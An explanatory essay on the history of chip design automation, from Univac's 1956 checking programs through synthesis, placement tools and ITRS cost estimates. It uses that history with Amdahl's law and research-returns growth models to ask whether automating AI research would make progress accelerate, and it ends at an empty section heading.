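# What the history of computers designing computers suggests about automated AI research

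## What does it mean for computers to design computers?

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that carries out or checks steps in the design of a chip. Engineers have used computers to help design new computers since the 1950s, and today they use EDA for virtually every chip. In the Purdue University lecture *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, Raghunathan notes that engineers can design only the simplest chips by hand. Chip design therefore provides a long record of a technology improving the tools used to build it.

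That record has drawn new interest because AI companies want AI systems to do the work of AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They think further automation could produce years of progress in months. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same.

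Chip design and automated AI research both contain a feedback loop, a process whose output improves the means of producing more of that output. Such a loop does not have to make progress faster and faster, partly because of the details of the work and partly because of simple arithmetic.

### A chip project from start to finish

Developing a leading chip takes a huge amount of work. AMD's MI455X, a processor for AI, has 320 billion transistors spread over twelve pieces of silicon. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into thirteen stages, which together take several years. The stages overlap, and engineers often have to return to an early stage because of a problem in a late one.

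A chip project begins with a specification, developed mostly by people. According to *Chip Design and R&D*, an overview from SIA, the US semiconductor industry's trade association, product managers, system architects and customers decide what the chip should do. They set targets for speed, power, size and delivery date, and the architects divide the chip into blocks. Computers help by running simulations that estimate how performance changes when an architect varies the size of a memory or the width of a connection.

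Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL), code that specifies what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle. It looks like an ordinary program but describes hardware whose parts all work at the same time. *Week 11 Part 1*, Reddi and Tschand's course notes on chip design, gives the example of a counter, an eight-bit register that adds one to its value every clock cycle, or returns to zero if the reset signal is on. A modern processor needs millions of lines of such code. Engineers reuse some blocks from older designs, license others, and write the rest new. Software then scans the code for mistakes.

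The next step is verification, which checks before manufacture that a design does what its specification says. In simulation, software runs the RTL on test inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference model. Engineers usually define which inputs are legal and have a tool generate millions of random cases within those bounds, instead of writing every test themselves. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, for example that a circuit never grants two requesters access to the same connection at once. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample. But somebody has to think of the property first, and proof engines run out of time or memory on large designs.

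No team can test every state of a modern processor, so people also have to decide when they have tested enough. Passing the tests for each block is not enough. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students take a real chip from specification to silicon. The course adds a trial on reprogrammable hardware before manufacture, because blocks that pass their own simulations may still fail to work together as a chip.

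People do much less in logic synthesis, which turns the RTL into gates. The factory supplies a library of ready-made components, each with a known size, delay and power use. Engineers specify the clock speed they need and the maximum area and power, and the software searches for a network of components that meets those requirements. The same RTL can yield billions of different networks, and the goals conflict because faster gates usually take more space and more power.

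Placement and wiring turn that network into a physical layout. Engineers usually sketch a floorplan first, with a processor core in one region and memory in another. Software then finds a position for each gate and routes the wires through ten to fifteen layers of metal. The distance between gates affects whether signals arrive in time. At a clock speed of 3 gigahertz, a signal has 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get from one register to the next, and Reddi and Tschand put the delay of a single long wire at 10 to 100 picoseconds. When a path is too slow, engineers can enlarge gates, move them closer together or go back and change the RTL, but fixing one path may break another. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting a design's quality from its code, notes that engineers often have to repeat placement and routing many times.

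Sign-off is the final set of checks and approvals required before a design goes to the factory. Software computes the delay on every signal path under favourable and unfavourable conditions of temperature, voltage and manufacture. It also checks the shapes in the layout against the factory's rules, and confirms that the layout matches the network of gates. All these checks rely on approximate models of how silicon behaves, so people still have to judge that the design will work.

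The designers then send the finished design to be manufactured, a step known as tape-out. Manufacturing, or fabrication, takes three to four months according to Wong and colleagues, and up to six according to Reddi and Tschand. Machines do the physical work while the designers wait. When the first chips arrive, engineers mount them on test boards, run software on them and look for faults, with only a limited view of the signals inside. A serious fault may require a second round of manufacturing, called a respin, because engineers can't patch a silicon circuit the way programmers patch code.

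Computers have long done most of the searching and checking, while people have said what they wanted and judged whether they got it. That division of labor is shifting. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an AI agent that took a small processor from a plain-language specification to a finished layout and through the physical sign-off checks, with no human intervention after the start.

### The chip loop and the AI research loop

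Raghunathan sums up the chip loop in a few lines of mock program code: design the next generation of chips using today's computers, and repeat forever. Putting faster chips in the computers that run the design tools lets engineers simulate more cases and try more layouts in a given time, which helps them design the next chips.

However, each new chip gives the design tools a bigger problem to solve. For many design tasks, even efficient methods need computation that grows with the square of the number of components. A chip with twice as many components then needs four times the computation, so a computer that is twice as fast takes twice as long on these tasks as its predecessor took for the previous chip. Engineers therefore need better algorithms as well as faster computers to keep up.

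Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new training method will improve a model, then write code and collect data for an experiment, run it and study the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible role for AI in each of these steps. AI systems can already write and debug code, look for patterns in results and, in some tests, predict better than human experts which of two ideas will work. There is less evidence that they can manage a large training run, which is spread over many machines and often needs people to step in when something goes wrong.

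If the experiments go well, the company trains a full model, which can take three months or more. Staff then evaluate what the model can do and whether it is safe, and the company decides whether to release it. The model can start helping to develop the next one before that decision, because companies use new systems internally first.

AI research differs most from chip design in how soon an improvement can be used. A better AI model can be used in the research almost at once, whereas better hardware has to wait for manufacture and construction. Another difference, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, is that AI systems could take over a growing share of the research, so that each improvement would speed up more of the process than the last.

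### Why one slow step can limit the whole

A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of a whole process even when other steps get faster. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the classic argument about bottlenecks in a paper on machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed at the time were "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to have to run one step at a time. He argued that even if engineers cut housekeeping by half or somewhat more, it would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors shared the remaining work.

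His paper had no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and software makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the software did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the speedup can never exceed five.

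The slow part also becomes most of the project. In the example, its share grows from a fifth to more than two thirds, so further improvement to the fast part hardly matters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar effect on its own AI research in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It reports that human review became a new bottleneck as AI systems helped staff produce more code.

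The law assumes a fixed job with a fixed slow part, but both can change. Engineers can work on the slow part next, and Amdahl observed that they had overcome one obstacle after another. People may also use a faster tool to take on a larger job instead of finishing the old one early. The ceiling of five holds for one way of dividing up the work, so it is little help in predicting what happens over decades of redesign.

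### When does a feedback loop accelerate?

Whether gains build on one another over time is a question for a growth model. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the usual one to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity across an economy. Researchers have since applied it to single technologies, computing hardware among them:

g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

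A is the performance of the technology, such as a chip's calculations per dollar, and g is A's growth rate. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 1, doubling performance halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

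The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Suppose first that research effort grows at a steady rate n, as when an industry adds 5% to its effort every year. The extra effort pushes g up at the rate λ·n, while the growing difficulty drags it down at the rate β·g. When g is low the push wins, and when g is high the drag wins, so g settles where the two are equal:

g = (λ/β) · n = r · n

When r is 2, effort that grows by 5% a year makes performance grow by 10% a year. This growth is exponential, but its rate stays constant. If effort stops growing, g falls towards zero, even if thousands of people are still working.

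Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define r as the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so the two definitions of r agree. When growth isn't steady, dividing one growth rate by the other gives only an approximation of r.

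If AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with a multiple of A makes g proportional to A^(λ−β). The feedback loop is present whatever the value of r, but growth accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling of performance takes about 71% as long as the one before. If λ stays at 1 and β is 1, r is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. If β is 2 instead, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

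This sort of acceleration has happened before. Davidson and colleagues point to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it.

The model is crude, and its predictions for r above 1 become absurd if one follows them far enough. Doublings that each take 71% as long as the last add up to a finite time, after which performance would be infinite. In reality r has to fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the same model and the same threshold, and calls the model highly simplistic. It may also leave out something important in the other direction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the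 feedback version counts only a growing number of AI workers, when AI systems could also become more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with those here.)

The most demanding assumption is that research effort keeps pace with performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats effort in AI research as a mix of human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems, with the growth of each weighted by its share of spending. If the inputs that grow at the same rate as performance make up a fixed 40% of spending, and the other inputs don't grow, then effort grows only 0.4 times as fast as performance, and r has to exceed 2.5 before growth accelerates. Chip design has similar limits, since a team that gets computers that are twice as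 fast does not get twice as many engineers or receive its chips from the factory in half the time.

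## How was chip design automated?

Early on, people hoped computers would do the creative part of computer design, using Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, to simplify a new computer's logic or even invent it. Engineers at Remington Rand Univac in Minnesota began with the drudgery instead. Cray and Kisch wrote in *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design* (1956) that they had considered the hard logical problems only superficially. They had turned to checking, layout and paperwork, which they thought took up most of the effort of developing a computer.

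### Checking and paperwork

Univac's designers built computers out of small plug-in magnetic switches. They wrote an equation for each switch, stating which other switches fed it. A typical system needed several hundred to several thousand equations, which took weeks or months to write. Designers then had to check the equations by hand, and Cray and Kisch thought a designer was hardly more likely to catch every error than to have made none.

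Their program ran on an existing computer, the Univac 1103. It rejected equations that broke the rules, for example by combining signals that arrived at different times, and cut checking from several weeks to several hours. It also simulated the new machine. The designer typed a pattern of 1s to show which buttons on the control panel to press, and the computer printed the state of the panel's lights as 1s and 0s. Finally, the program assigned the switches to cabinets and printed several hundred pages of wiring instructions. People still wrote all the equations, but they now had time to work out several versions of a machine in full and compare them.

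*The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (Kloomok, Case and Graff, 1958) describes how IBM similarly used its 704 and 705 computers to help develop the 7000 series. Draftsmen had previously drawn the logic diagrams. Under the new system, an engineer made a rough sketch, clerks coded it for punched cards, and the computer checked the logic and printed a finished diagram. The system replaced drafting partly with another routine job, since the clerks needed no knowledge of circuits and could learn the work in about a week. The program kept each block where the engineer had drawn it, because engineers would have struggled to follow their own logic in a new arrangement.

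Engineers had to change their habits too. Case, Correia and colleagues (1981), in *Design Automation in IBM*, recall that computers proved "unforgiving and autocratic". A program couldn't recognize, as a person could, that two slightly different names meant the same wire, and engineers could no longer wait until late in a project to correct details. But automation let them manage far larger machines. IBM's large processors grew from about 9,000 logic circuits in the 7094 II to 460,000 in the 3081. Older computers helped design newer ones at each stage. For example, the design programs for the System/360, which Spence, Griffith and colleagues (1964) described in *Solid Logic Design Automation*, ran on the IBM 7090.

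### Simulating a circuit

A logic diagram treats every signal as on or off, but the voltages in a real circuit rise and fall. Engineers used to study them by building a trial circuit and measuring it. SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, let them predict the voltages instead. The user describes the components and how they connect. At every junction, the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out, which gives the program one equation per junction. The program solves all the equations together, moves forward by a small time step, and repeats this until it has calculated how each voltage changes.

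*The Life of SPICE* (Nagel, 2004) traces the circuit simulator to a class project, which the students would pass if Professor Donald Pederson approved of the result. Pederson presented SPICE publicly in 1973. Berkeley gave it away, and students who had learned on it asked for copies when they took jobs in industry. On the university's mainframe, it could handle circuits of only about 25 transistors. Thirty years later, its descendants could handle about 25,000, but chips by then had tens of millions.

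SPICE replaced much of the building and measuring. Engineers chose which variations to try, and they had to know enough to set up the simulation sensibly. Nagel remembers a student who entered a temperature of 0, which meant absolute zero in that version, and the next night tried 0.0000000001, which is almost the same temperature.

### A rule book two pages long

In the 1970s, almost no one outside a semiconductor company could get a chip made. Each manufacturing process had its own book of layout rules, often 40 pages or more, which set the minimum widths of shapes and the gaps between them. Layout designers packed the shapes together by hand to save space. The layouts were then cut by hand into sheets of film, which were used to make the masks for printing the chip.

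Lynn Conway of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) set out to simplify all this. Conway (2012) recounts in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that in 1977 she expressed every rule as a multiple of one length, lambda (λ). She defined λ as half the largest of a process's minimum widths and gaps. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide. If λ is 2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), a 3λ wire is 6 microns wide. When a newer process reduces λ to 1 micron, the same drawing gives a wire 3 microns wide.

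The rules wasted some space on the chip, and critics at PARC dismissed the early designs as toys. But the rules filled only two pages, and a designer could follow them without knowing much about the factory. In 1979 Mead and Conway published a textbook, and twelve universities taught from it that autumn. According to the University of Michigan's *VLSI Timeline*, 124 designers submitted 82 projects for a shared production run, and the packaged chips went out 29 days after the deadline.

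Separating design from manufacture did not automate any task itself, but it made later automation easier, because programs can generate and check shapes on a simple grid much faster than shapes with arbitrary angles and curves. The separation also let people who understood whole computer systems design chips themselves.

### Placement and wiring

IBM's engineers decided where to place each component in the company's early transistor computers. Later, IBM's programs made an initial layout by placing closely connected components near one another, then swapped components to improve it. Trying every arrangement was impractical, because even 20 components can fill 20 positions in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

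Suppose gates A, B, C and D sit in a row in that order, and wires join A to C, A to D and B to D. The wires span 2, 3 and 2 positions, for a total length of 7. Swapping A and B gives the order B, A, C, D and a total of 6. Swapping B and C then gives C, A, B, D and a total of 4. Swapping B and D gives C, A, D, B, where every wire joins neighbours and the total is 3, the shortest possible.

A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck, because sometimes every single swap makes the layout worse even though a better one lies several swaps away. Simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal, deals with this by accepting some bad swaps. If a swap adds Δ to the total wire length, the program accepts it with this probability:

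P = e^(−Δ/T)

T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. When T is 1, the program accepts a swap that adds 1 unit of wire about 37% of the time. When T is 0.2, the program accepts the same swap less than 1% of the time. The layout therefore changes freely at first and then settles.

Intel used a Berkeley program of this kind, TimberWolf, on its 386 processor in the 1980s. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* says the idea "seemed rather chaotic at best", but the results were good, especially when the program had plenty of time to run on a mainframe.

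Many wiring programs used a method that Lee of Bell Laboratories had described in detail. It works on a grid with two pins to connect and some blocked squares between them. The program writes 0 at the first pin, 1 in each free square next to it, 2 in each free square next to those, and so on. If the second pin gets the number 9, the shortest route has nine steps, and the program finds it by tracing back through 8, 7, 6 and so on to 0. The method always finds a path if there is one, but each finished wire is an obstacle for later wires. IBM's later programs first planned each connection as if the chip were empty, then moved wires out of crowded areas.

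These programs rarely finished the job. On circuit boards, technicians could add the missing connections with loose wires, but nobody can do that inside a chip. By 1981 IBM's software was completing 96% of the connections on more than 90% of chips, and people added the rest with an interactive editor. At Intel, software laid out the standard blocks, so designers could concentrate on areas where hand work still made the chip faster or smaller, such as the data path (the circuits that carry numbers and calculate with them).

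### From a description to gates

By the late 1970s, engineers at some companies were in effect designing each chip's logic twice. At IBM, they described a chip's behaviour in flow charts, which they could simulate, and then worked out by hand which gates would produce that behaviour. Intel's team for the 286 processor wrote a register-transfer level (RTL) description and then translated it by hand into drawings of gates and transistors.

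Programs for simplifying logic already existed, but they reduced every circuit to two layers, a set of AND gates feeding an OR gate. This works for small circuits, but some large ones need far too many gates. For example, a two-layer circuit that detects whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on needs 524,288 AND gates. A chain of 19 small gates, each comparing two signals, can do the same thing.

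John Darringer, a researcher at IBM, gave up on finding the best possible circuit. As he explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010), his program translated the description into gates in a simple-minded way and then looked for small improvements that left the behaviour unchanged. Take this output:

(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

A literal translation uses three gates. A rewriting rule can take out the shared a:

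a AND (b OR c)

This version gives the same answer as the original for every input and uses two gates. The program repeats steps like this thousands of times, then replaces the general gates with specific ones from the factory's library.

Timing complicates the choice between equivalent circuits. Combining four signals with two-input AND gates always takes three gates. In a chain, the first two signals pass through all three gates and the last passes through only one, while in a balanced tree every signal passes through two. The tree is usually faster, but the chain is better when the signal that passes through only one gate arrives late.

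Darringer's managers told him that others had tried this and that it couldn't work. On one early chip, his program beat the human designer by one circuit, and the designer went through every page of the result before he agreed. Then a project to design 100 chips started late and without enough staff, and its manager decided to risk using the program. It eventually produced 96 of the chips with no manual design, though Darringer's team had to visit the designers every week to fix its mistakes.

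General Electric had a similar experience in the early 1980s. A member of its team recalls in Electronic Design's *Technology X* that in the first test, on a circuit of about 70 gates, the computer's version was 30% smaller and 30% faster than the manual one. Designers who had spent months on a circuit didn't believe a computer had matched it in hours. To convince them, the team had to write another program that turned the result back into a drawing. The company Synopsys grew out of that work and announced its Design Compiler in 1988.

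Synthesis became practical partly because engineers accepted limits on what they could design. They used a common clock so that they could consider what a circuit does separately from how fast it does it. They chose gates from a standard library instead of adjusting individual transistors. Intel's project groups fought the library because each wanted its own special gates. For the 486 processor, introduced in 1989, the company used synthesis only for the control logic, which directs the data path. People still designed the data path by hand.

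Engineers who had drawn logic gates now wrote code. As Gelsinger and colleagues wrote, "logic designers have become programmers." Writing register-transfer-level (RTL) code that the early tools could translate took skill, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan notes, and so did specifying the right limits on speed and size.

### Reusing blocks

Engineers also saved design work by reusing existing blocks. Intel carried parts of the 286 into the 386 almost unchanged, and by the 1990s companies were selling designs for processors and other large blocks for others to put on their chips. Engineers who would once have designed such a block themselves now selected one, configured it and connected it to the other blocks.

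Kahng (2001) argued in *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* that making blocks easier to reuse improved productivity but reduced density and performance, since a general block does not fit any one chip perfectly. Designers could also fill the extra space with memory, which takes little design effort because it repeats one small cell. Kahng cited a Japanese projection that memory would cover 94% of a chip by 2014 if design effort stayed level, but he did not see this as a way to make valuable chips.

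Together, reuse and synthesis made it harder for anyone to know a design fully. EEJournal's *Magnitudes of Mystery* goes as far as to say that, in detail, modern digital hardware "was actually designed by no one". Engineers choose and connect the large blocks, but few could explain the purpose of a given group of transistors in the finished layout.

### Attempts to automate the whole job

Some researchers wanted to automate chip design all at once rather than gradually. Dave Johannsen, a Caltech student whose data path supplied examples for Mead and Conway's textbook, presented a program called Bristle Blocks in 1979. He called it a silicon compiler because it was meant to turn a short description into a chip, as a compiler turns source code into a program. Given about a page of text, it produced a complete layout, with a data path in the middle, control logic beside it and connection pads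 around the edge.

That fixed plan made the program work but also limited it. Johannsen helped found Silicon Compilers, a company whose tools Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to design the data path of a small computer, the MicroVAX I. But synthesis with standard gates suited a much wider range of chips and became the normal method. The compiler idea survived in narrower tools, such as programs that generate a memory of any requested size.

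In the 1980s other groups built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. At Carnegie Mellon University, Kowalski's Design Automation Assistant used such rules to choose the registers and arithmetic units for a processor. DEC used a rule-based program, SID, to generate more than 90% of the logic in the processor of its VAX 9000 mainframe. Expert systems then faded as a separate kind of design tool, but their rules often did much the same thing as synthesis. Darringer found that people at Stanford saw his rewriting program as AI, while compiler specialists at Berkeley saw it as an application of compiler techniques.

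EURISKO was the most ambitious of these programs, because it could change its own methods. Douglas Lenat of Stanford gave it heuristics, or rules of thumb, and let it modify them and invent new ones. In the early 1980s he and two colleagues applied it to circuits with several layers of transistors, which laboratories were just learning to make. Human designers had little experience with such circuits, so a program had a fair chance of finding something new. It found some new compact devices, including one that performed two logic functions at once. Chip companies did not build their design methods on these discoveries, and in 1984 Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to encode common-sense knowledge by hand. EURISKO's ability to modify itself did not start a lasting run of improvements in chip design.

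The US defence research agency DARPA returned to full automation in 2018 with a programme called IDEA, which aimed to lay out a chip, its package or a circuit board within 24 hours without human help. Kahng, who had argued in 2001 that synthesis, placement and wiring needed to become a push-button process, led OpenROAD, the project that built a free, open-source version of that process. OpenROAD can turn RTL into a finished layout on its own, and engineers and students have used it for hundreds of chips, many of them on older and cheaper manufacturing processes. Companies making the most advanced chips still rely mainly on commercial tools. OpenROAD's users still have to supply the RTL and the limits on speed and size, and DARPA's 24-hour goal didn't include the months of work that come before layout.

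### Did the work disappear or move?

Automation greatly reduced the work needed to design any given circuit. Companies no longer needed people to draw logic diagrams or cut film, and synthesis shortened gate design from months to hours. If chips had stayed the same size, design teams could have become very small.

But Intel's chips grew from 134,000 transistors in the 286 in 1982 to 1.2 million in the 486 in 1989. About 100 people designed the 486, and Gelsinger and colleagues write that the team would have had to be much larger without better tools. Intel doubted that it could find, train or pay for so many engineers. It used automation more to design a chip it couldn't otherwise have built than to design the old one with fewer people.

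Some of the work moved to a higher level of description, from transistors to gates and from gates to register-transfer level (RTL), and some shifted to making the tools. For Intel's 486, the head of microprocessor development gave up 15 positions from his budget so that the company's tools group could hire engineers. Other people designed the standard gates or measured their delays so that the software could use them.

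Progress to higher levels of abstraction also slowed. Intel adopted RTL as the starting point for the 286, and Gelsinger and colleagues found that it was still the starting point decades later, with no higher-level synthesis in use for processors. For some kinds of chip, engineers do use tools that work from more abstract descriptions. Kahng saw a basic difficulty: designers want to work at a higher level, but the behaviour of individual wires matters more as transistors shrink. A description that leaves out the wires makes it hard to predict whether the finished chip will be fast enough.

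Automation followed a fairly consistent order. At Intel it moved up from layout to circuits and then to logic, and at each level programs usually checked human work before they generated any themselves. In 1956, Univac's program also began by checking equations that people had written. At IBM, Darringer could trust his rewriting program partly because colleagues had already built software that proved whether a set of gates matched its description. Such a test is much harder to write for the decision about what a chip should do, and people kept making that decision throughout.

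These handovers were all slow. Kahng estimated that a leading-edge method could take as long as five to seven years to get from publication to production use. Designers distrusted results they couldn't read and disliked giving up control of the details, and a manager who relied on a new tool was risking an entire chip. As a result, engineers often designed the newest chips with methods that researchers had developed for much older ones.

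## Did automated design make computers improve faster and faster?

Chips improved very quickly while engineers automated their design, but the pace hardly changed. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a leading processor has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes this growth, about 35% a year with continuous compounding, as remarkably steady for nearly half a century. During those years, engineers stopped drawing layouts by hand and began generating gates from code. If better tools had made each improvement come sooner than the last, the time between doublings should have shrunk.

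Progress in computing did speed up over a longer period. Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote in *What Next?* (1999) that between 1890 and 1960 the performance available for a given price doubled only every seven years. By the time he was writing, the industry expected a doubling every 18 months, and he thought progress seemed to be accelerating. But he divided the record into three growth curves, the first of which ended as transistors replaced older components. At that time computers helped designers mainly with checking and paperwork, so transistors are a likelier cause of that change of pace than design automation.

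### What did design tools save?

The best-known estimates of what design tools achieved come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that chip companies used to coordinate their research. Industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produced it, and Kahng (2002) counted more than 800 contributors to the 2001 edition. That edition's design chapter, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design*, estimated that a chip for a handheld organizer cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design methods since 1993.

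They repeated the exercise in the ITRS's 2009 edition and the ITRS's 2011 edition, for larger chips meant for portable consumer devices.

| Edition | Logic gates on the chip | Hardware design cost | Hardware design cost without the advances | Ratio | Design cost including software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 million | $15.1 million | $342 million | 23 | not given |
| 2009 | 31.6 million | $15.7 million | about $1,800 million | 115 | $45.3 million |
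| 2011 | 48.9 million | $25.7 million | about $7,708 million | 300 | $39.8 million |

People often quote the 2011 estimate as $40 million against $7.7 billion, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* does, citing a talk by Kahng. But the $40 million includes the software that runs on the chip, while the $7.7 billion covers only hardware. Comparing hardware costs alone gives a 300-fold saving instead of about 190-fold.

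The model behind these figures is simple:

design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × yearly cost of a designer and tools

At the ITRS's request, the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated that a designer completed 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. A chip with 3 million gates would therefore take 750 designer-years at 1990 productivity and 33 at 2001 productivity. A designer-year cost roughly $457,000 in pay, overheads and software licences, so the design would cost $342 million at 1990 productivity and $15 million at 2001 productivity.

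The saving is therefore the productivity estimate expressed in dollars. The ratio of 23 for 2001 is 91,000 divided by 4,000, and the ratio of 300 for 2011 is 1.2 million divided by 4,000. The 2009 ratio doesn't quite fit, because the productivity figures in the same edition imply about 150. The cost without new tools rose from $342 million to $7.7 billion mostly because the chip in the example had 16 times as many gates. It would have risen almost as much if the tools had not improved after 2001.

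No company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable device, or hired people for the 12,000 designer-years that the estimate implies. The ITRS acknowledged that without better tools, companies might have settled for chips with "less valuable content". The estimates are therefore a better guide to which chips became affordable than to how much money anyone saved.

The productivity figures are also uncertain. A Japanese industry group estimated that designers completed 360,000 gates of new logic a year in 1999, while Gartner/Dataquest's figure was 56,000. The consulting firm Semico reported in *DAC 2011* (2011) that people at the industry's main design conference were questioning the ITRS cost chart. Several said it relied on one company's data and showed the cost of a single design.

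Some of the gains look like forecasts that later editions reported as past results. The 2001 edition forecast that an "intelligent testbench", a tool to automate much of verification, would raise productivity by 37.5% in 2003. The 2009 edition still listed a gain of exactly 37.5% for 2003, but attributed it to a different set of verification tools. It listed the intelligent testbench under 2011 instead, and the next full edition moved it to 2012.

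### Turning the savings into growth rates

Productivity accelerated only if its yearly percentage growth rose. Larger savings in each edition don't show this by themselves, because the total gain since 1993 gets larger every year even at a constant growth rate.

The later estimates give no higher yearly rate of improvement than the first. A 23-fold gain from 1993 to 2001 is about 48% a year, compounded. The 2009 estimate gives a 115-fold gain over the 14 years to 2007, or 40% a year. The 2011 estimate gives a 300-fold gain over the 16 years to 2009, which is 43% a year, or 39% with the mismatched figure of $40 million.

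These rates are also too high, because the starting figure of 4,000 gates dates from 1990, not 1993. The ITRS contributors put productivity growth from 1990 at 32.8% a year up to 2001 and 31.2% a year up to 2011. Separating these overlapping periods gives growth of about 33% a year from 1990 to 2001 and about 29% a year from 2001 to 2011. The estimates are too rough for such a small difference to mean much, but they show no sign of acceleration.

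An update of the model suggests a similar pace. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) reports that the 2013 version put the cost of designing a consumer chip, including software, at $45.4 million, and at $1 billion without the advances made after 2000. This is a 22-fold saving over 13 years, or 27% a year. All of these rates are calculated from modelled costs, and nobody observed the chips being designed both with and without the advances.

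Kahng and colleagues tested versions of a leading placement-and-wiring program from 2010 to 2015 on the same three designs. On average, layouts from the oldest version used 13% more wire and 9% more power than layouts from the newest. These are modest gains for five years, but the test measured only the quality of the layouts, not how much of the engineers' time the program saved.

On a more advanced manufacturing process, the two oldest versions of the tool left more than 5,000 violations of the factory's layout rules in one of the designs, so they couldn't produce a usable chip. Some of the work on the newer versions had gone into handling harder rules. A tool can improve a lot in this way without making the next chip quicker to design.

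### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s the industry was worried that design would hold chips back. William Spencer of SEMATECH, an American chip research consortium, described a "design productivity crisis" in *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997). The complexity of chips was growing by about 60% a year, while the amount of circuitry a designer could complete was growing by only about 20%. After ten years the difference compounds to:

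(1.6 / 1.2)^10 ≈ 18

If nothing else changed, a company that needed 100 designers for its leading chip would need about 1,800 ten years later. Spencer expected design costs, team sizes and design times to become major barriers to the industry's growth.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how fast productivity and complexity grow. If productivity grows at the ITRS's 31% a year instead of 20%, the ten-year gap is about sevenfold. If complexity also grows more slowly, doubling every two years, the gap is only about twofold. The ITRS counted reused circuitry as part of a designer's output, which partly explains its higher rate.

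Reuse closed much of the gap. The ITRS productivity figures list nine advances between 1993 and 2009, which together multiply output by 300. Three of them are the reuse of small, large and very large blocks, and another is the use of many identical processor cores on one chip. Those four multiply output by about 37. The other five, which include automatic placement and wiring, better verification software and a closely linked set of tools from RTL to layout, multiply it by about 8, or only about 12% a year over the 19 years from 1990 to 2009.

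The division is rough, since engineers need good software to connect and check reused blocks. One of the other five advances was the "tall-thin engineer", a person rather than a tool, who could take a block all the way from RTL to layout. Still, most of the recorded gain came from copying existing circuits. Copying saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't make designers faster at producing new designs.

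Companies also used more people. A commentator from the design-tool industry wrote in Electronic Design that each generation of chips needed more designers, because complexity grew faster than toolmakers could automate the work. He contrasted this with supermarkets and banks, where automation was eliminating jobs. By contrast, the ITRS model's example chips took 33 designer-years in 2001 and only 41 in 2011. But the model describes one kind of consumer chip, and its contributors also wrote of "soaring verification team sizes".

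Some of the gap never closed. A new manufacturing process typically allows twice as many transistors in the same area, but Kahng and colleagues report that since 2007, leading products had achieved only about 1.6 times the density with each new process. After three new processes, a chip has about half the density that manufacturing allows. Better tools might have recovered some of the lost density, so design limited progress to some extent even when Moore's law seemed to be on schedule.

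### Eighteen times the research effort

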